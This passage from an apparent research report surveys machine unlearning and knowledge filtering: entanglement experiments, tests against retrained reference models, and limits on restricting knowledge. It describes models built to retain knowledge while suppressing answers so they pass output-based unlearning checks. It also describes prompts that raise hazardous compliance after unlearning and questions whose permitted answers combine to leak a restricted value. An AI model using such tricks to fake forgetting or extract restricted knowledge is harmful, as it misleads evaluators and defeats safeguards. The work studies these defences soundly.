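These comparisons vary the method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead varied the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same. Researchers had long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the wanted and unwanted knowledge share structure inside the network, or are "entangled", but nobody had tested this directly.

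Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, using Shilov's selective gradient masking to push biology knowledge into a small reserved part of each network. They applied the masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training and did not delete the reserved part afterwards. By three measures, including maximum mean discrepancy, the representations of biology articles and other articles moved further apart as the share of masked training grew, with most of the change between 40% and 60%.

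They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods. The table compares the damage to other knowledge in the most entangled model with that in the least entangled ones, at the same level of forgetting.

| Unlearning method | Reduction in damage |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower |
| Moving the weights away from their starting point | About 1.3 times lower |

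The third result is weak because the models' margins of error overlap. RMU did very little damage in any model. Still, the trend was the same for all three methods, and gradient ascent and the third method also produced the same order on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the retain set did not protect.

The experiment rules out differences in data or method as the explanation, but it does not fully isolate the effect of entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues note that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. For example, gradient masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which alone might make it easier to remove.

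*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) tests whether entanglement predicts which facts survive removal. Entanglement is measured outside the model, by linking names that appear together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about American senators. Each name in a prompt contributes 1 to the prompt's score, multiplied by 0.85 for every link between that name and a central figure. A prompt that names one central figure and one person two links away therefore scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

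Across four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, higher scores went with better recall before unlearning, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Training on generic replacement text weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, while gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs turned it negative in every case, between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

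They also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while keeping the question the same, and recall moved in the direction each correlation predicted. They interpret this as evidence of cause and effect. But raising the score means naming more people or things, which may also give the model more clues. Extra clues are a less likely explanation for the reversal under gradient ascent, although the names themselves might trigger the suppression. The correlations after gradient ascent are also small, accounting for only 2% to 6% of the variation in recall.

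### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

The most convincing evidence of removal is that an unlearned model behaves like one trained without the data, both before and after the two models receive the same further training. Training a large model again without the data usually takes too much compute. Benchmarks such as TOFU avoid this problem by teaching the facts in a short extra round of training, which takes little compute to repeat without the data to be forgotten.

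Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied how to compare an unlearned model with one never trained on the facts to be forgotten, and how much evaluators can tell without that comparison. They taught small models two groups of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep, and gave a reference model the same training without the first group. They did this for 45 combinations of model and random seed, and evaluated 820 unlearned models.

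Matching the reference on the training sentences was a poor test of whether a model had forgotten the facts. When Yang and Yeung reworded those facts, the unlearned models that had looked adequate had an average loss 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts. Since the loss is −log p, this corresponds to about 17 times the probability.

A single retrained model is also an imprecise reference. Repeating its training often shifted the loss on individual facts, and the margin needed to cover 90% of these shifts ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across model families. An unlearned model whose loss differs from the reference's by less than this margin may be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

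Without a reference, an evaluator can compare the model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar facts that it never learned, after subtracting the loss of the model from before it learned either group. If the forgotten facts are still easier, some knowledge remains. This requires enough facts. With m forgotten facts and n unseen ones, the smallest p-value that a rank test can produce is:

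1 / C(m + n, m)

With four target facts and four unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. An evaluator who checks 20 candidates at the 5% level needs a p-value of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 to reject one, so the test could never reject a model, however much it retained. With 16 unseen facts, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845, which is below that threshold. In a final check with new wordings, this version rejected the model that still had the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But passing was weak evidence of removal, since only 28% of the candidates that passed were within retraining noise of the never-learned level.

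Tests based only on outputs can also be completely wrong. Yang and Yeung built models that kept all their knowledge but had artificially lowered scores for the answers they were supposed to have forgotten. In 12 of the 45 cases, such a model passed every output-based check, although retraining would have immediately revealed the retained knowledge.

They also proved a limit on choosing between unlearned models without a reference. Under their assumptions, an evaluator can reliably pick an adequate model only if the available measurements determine how well the reference would do on the forgotten facts. If two situations produce the same measurements but require different levels of forgetting, the evaluator must make the same choice in both and will be wrong in at least one.

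A model that never saw a removed fact can still infer it when the retained text implies it, as the rules of multiplication imply that 17 × 24 = 408. On TOFU, the reference model, which never saw the removed text, had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the removed answers, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions. The test rejected every unlearned model because passing would have required doing worse than the reference. Evaluators who use WMDP usually aim for 25%, the score for guessing, but a model that never saw the removed text would score higher where permitted textbooks imply some of the answers.

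## How far the impossibility theorems apply to restricting knowledge

The impossibility theorems for fair representations concern a protected attribute of each new record, such as race. The papers that proved them do not apply them to a body of knowledge. The theorems limit what a developer can keep out of a language model only if their assumptions also hold in that setting. The comparisons in this section are this report's own reasoning, not published results, except where a named source is given for them.

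### Questions that need a restricted fact

Zhao and Gordon proved that if a classifier's decisions are independent of group, its error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. To apply this to knowledge, let the two groups be questions inside and outside a restricted subject. Suppose the right answer is "yes" to 80% of the questions inside it and 50% of those outside. A model that had to answer "yes" equally often in both groups would have error rates adding up to at least 30%. But developers usually want the model to treat the two groups differently, for example by refusing restricted questions, so the bound does not apply.

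What the developer does want is a model with no information about the restricted facts. This has a cost of its own. Suppose legitimate users ask 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and 50 of the answers depend on a restricted fact. A model that knows everything gets all 1,000 right. If nothing in the permitted knowledge favours any of the four options, a model without the fact gets only a quarter of the 50 right on average, so its accuracy is at most 96.25%. In general:

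unavoidable loss = q × (1 − g)

Here q is the share of legitimate questions that need a restricted fact, and g is the best possible chance of answering them without it. In the example, the loss is 0.05 × 0.75, or 3.75 percentage points.

If permitted knowledge rules out two of the four options, g rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 2.5 points. But someone who needs the same fact for a harmful purpose benefits equally from the narrower choice. If g is 1, legitimate users lose nothing, but removing the fact gives no protection. For any single fact, then, protection and the loss to legitimate users rise together, and the overall loss is small only if those users seldom need the fact.

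The average loss can be small even when a few people lose a lot, as it can in Zhao and Gordon's theorem. Suppose virologists ask 1% of all questions, and 40% of their questions need restricted facts, compared with 0.1% of everyone else's. With g at 0.25, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy on the virologists' questions falls by 30 points.

The loss may be tiny when counted in bits. By the reasoning in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, a developer who removes a random ten-digit phone number has to give up only the 33 bits that specify it. But the paper's method for perfect erasure requires a list of all possible representations and their probabilities. According to the paper, this list may be hard to estimate from little data. Nobody could write one for all the text a language model might have learned from.

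### What the prompt contains and what the weights contain

Cerrato's team argued that a noise-free network keeps all the information in its input if every layer is one-to-one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for language models of the standard design, in which two different prompts almost never give the same representation at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. An engineer can break the property on purpose, such as by giving two words identical embeddings. Nikolaou's team ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same representation.

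The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a model's internal states. Starting at the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. The algorithm needs the states at every position in a layer. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

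All of this concerns information in the prompt. Let s be the prompt, θ the weights, r the representation the model computes from them, and F a restricted fact. Processing cannot create information about F:

I(r; F) ≤ I(s, θ; F)

If the prompt and the weights together contain no information about F, no representation computed from them does either. The one-to-one theorem therefore doesn't limit how thoroughly a filter can keep a fact out of the weights. It is a reason to doubt that a model can be kept from representing a passage the user has pasted in, because the passage remains in the representation even if later layers don't use it. The same property helps developers detect dangerous requests, since a request's subject is also in the prompt.

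### Unknown users and unknown tasks

Lechner and colleagues showed that demographic parity can't be guaranteed for every population by considering a population made up only of people whom a classifier treats differently. A similar argument rules out any guarantee about how often a model fails. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 dangerous prompts. Someone who finds one of the prompts that gets a harmful answer can send it every time, so the failure rate for that person is close to 100%.

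A guarantee that the weights contain no information about a fact does not have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on who asks or what they ask. It also covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet, since no later use of the weights alone can bring out information that they lack. By contrast, the guarantee that Shen and colleagues proved for unknown tasks holds only where the representation predicts the task label well. Proving that a fact is absent is difficult, however, and none of the retraining tests can do it for a large model.

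The least-privilege theorem of Stadler and colleagues assumes that a representation serves one task and that every other attribute of the record is sensitive. A general-purpose model has no single task, so a requirement to reveal nothing beyond the task has no clear meaning for it. The developer instead names the knowledge to be withheld. The theorem doesn't rule that out, and Stadler and colleagues accept that hiding one chosen attribute is sometimes possible.

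Their idea of fundamental leakage applies better to restricting knowledge. A permitted answer reveals whatever can be inferred from it, and a general-purpose model gives many permitted answers. Suppose a restricted quantity has 1,024 equally likely values, and users may ask yes/no questions about it, such as whether it lies in the upper half of the range. Each well-chosen question doubles the chance of guessing the value, so true answers to ten such questions identify it. A developer who approves the questions one at a time might not notice that together they reveal the value.

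### Fairness in general-purpose models

Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that a general-purpose language model as a whole cannot meet the standard definitions of fairness. Fairness through unawareness fails because text has no race or gender column to delete. Even explicit mentions are hard to remove without losing other information. If a sentence explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because of a childhood in Portugal, replacing "Portugal" with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Implicit signs are harder still to remove, because even pronoun use can indicate a writer's social status.

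Some researchers cite Lechner's theorem to argue that no model can be fair in every setting, and add that different uses need different information. A lender may have to ignore gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone drafting an email about a conflict at work may want it to convey the gender dynamics. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in at least one setting would leave a model of little use.

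Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop these arguments mathematically or measure how far a model can satisfy existing definitions of fairness, and that new definitions might avoid the problems. Lechner's theorem rules out a guarantee for all populations, but the gaps in the populations a model actually serves may be small. Anthis and colleagues also consider it infeasible with current methods to change a model's use of an attribute for only one task. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks weaken that claim because their edit works while the model runs, so an employer could apply it to job applications and a hospital could leave it off. Someone still has to identify each setting and test the model there, which is close to what Anthis and colleagues recommend.

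The argument about unawareness applies much less to technical knowledge, because a precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, whereas signs of gender appear throughout ordinary writing. The argument about settings still applies fully, because the same knowledge can be useful in one setting and dangerous in another. Details of a software vulnerability help some people repair it and help attackers exploit it, and a single set of weights gives both groups the same details. Separate modules or a restricted database can give trusted users more knowledge than others, but only if the developer controls access.

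### When concepts overlap inside a network

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026), Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues presented a theorem about removal itself. They tried to make text-to-image models unable to draw a chosen object, such as a horse. A robust method has to stop the model from drawing a horse even when the prompt mentions only a jockey at a racetrack. It should also leave the model's ability to draw donkeys and zebras intact.

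The theorem describes each object by the region that its prompts occupy in one layer of the network. The overlap κ is the share of the target's region that other objects also cover. If ε is the highest remaining chance of drawing the target for any prompt, and γ is the average distance by which the edit moves the representations of other objects, then:

γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

L limits how quickly the chance of drawing an object can change as the representation changes. The team estimated L at 0.174, and κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. With ε at 0.05, the bound is about 4.4 for horses and 1.5 for castles.

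The proof needs two further assumptions, and both are doubtful. The first is that the edit moves everything near the horse region as far as it moves the horses. But a donkey prompt that never produced a horse already meets the requirement for erasure and doesn't need to move, so an edit that could distinguish donkeys from horses might escape the bound. The second is that at least a share κ of the prompts for other objects fall in the overlap. But κ measures how much of the horse region is covered, which can be far more than the share of other prompts that fall there. If seven of 100 equally common objects overlap with horses, at most 7% of the prompts can fall in the overlap, even when κ is 0.81.

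The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. Wang's team tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four animals and a castle as targets. The table shows averages for five of the methods.

| Method | Target gone when named | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Related objects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
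| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |

None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of related objects. STEREO's damage also increased with overlap. It moved the representations of related objects by 76 units for castles, 234 for cats and 257 for dogs, roughly in proportion to κ. But it preserved 32% of related objects for castles, 28% for cats and 2% for dogs, so the loss of usable images was not proportional to the distance moved. That distance, which the theorem limits, is therefore a poor measure of lost usefulness. Wang and colleagues tested only everyday objects, not harmful content.

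Language models show signs of the same trade-off. Wybitul's team found that unlearning did less damage in models whose representations of biology were further from those of other subjects. Shah and colleagues used the links between names to predict, before any unlearning, which questions a model would still answer afterwards, with an AUC of up to 0.834. Ronchetti's method for protecting harmless questions may not escape the trade-off either, since it can leak through an indirect route. On Qwen3.5-4B, it lowered compliance with hazardous requests to 1.5%. When a legitimate scientific example preceded the request, compliance was 15.8%, compared with 37.4% before unlearning.

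The theorem doesn't limit data filtering, because it compares an edited model with the original. A model trained from scratch on filtered data has different representations throughout, regardless of its capabilities.

### Harmless pieces that combine

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, raise an objection that applies to filtering as well as unlearning. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. Even if a developer removed every description of an attack on a computer system, the model might still reconstruct one from basic programming concepts.

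Checking each document separately may not keep a model from learning a secret. Suppose a secret four-digit code is the last four digits of the sum of two random numbers, which appear in separate documents. Either number alone leaves all 10,000 codes equally likely, so a filter that scores one document at a time has no basis for removing either. A model that learns both numbers can add them to get the code. Lechner and colleagues proved the fairness version, in which two sets of features can each be harmless alone but allow complete discrimination together. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, since 10,000 documents form about 50 million pairs.

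We don't know how often dangerous knowledge divides up this neatly. Barez and colleagues offer arguments and examples but do not measure how often models rebuild knowledge that a developer has removed. O'Brien's filtered models evidently could not work out the answers to the harder biology test from the rest of their training, but stronger models are better at combining facts.

### Losing the ability to recognise danger

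Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge can create blind spots. A model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may miss one in code it is asked to check, or write one itself.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a model without the restricted knowledge cannot tell them from 150 harmless ones. It can refuse all 200 and turn away 150 legitimate users, or accept all 200, including the 50 dangerous ones. If it refuses some at random, it will make some errors of both kinds. More training in when to refuse cannot help, because the model lacks the information it needs to tell the dangerous requests from the harmless ones.

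This problem probably affects fine distinctions more than broad ones, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models still recognised medical text but were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model may similarly recognise that a request concerns chemistry but not that one step in it is dangerous.

The blind spot matters less when the user would need the missing knowledge from the model, since a model without it can give little help. It matters more when the user supplies the dangerous material, or when the model acts on its own and could cause an accident. A company that runs its own model can have a second, unfiltered model check the requests, but someone who downloads the weights can leave that check out.

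### Why filtering can still seem almost free

Under these arguments, restricting knowledge should cause losses, yet O'Brien's filtered models showed none on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. Both can be true because the loss falls on questions that need the removed facts, and general tests contain few such questions. In the example with the virologists, accuracy fell by 30 points for them but by less than 0.4 points overall. On a test of 1,000 questions with 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so an ordinary comparison would probably miss the overall loss.

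Performance does drop on tests closer to the removed subject. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM3-open, a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins, was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins. A vaccine designer would notice the difference, but most other users would not. Model size also matters, since a small model may lose little because it could never answer specialists' questions.

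Precise details suit filtering because both q and g are low. Cybersecurity is harder. A filter that removes only descriptions of attacks may leave g high, because a capable model can rebuild many of them from its general knowledge of programming. To lower g, the developer would also have to remove some of that knowledge, which would raise q because ordinary programmers need it every day.
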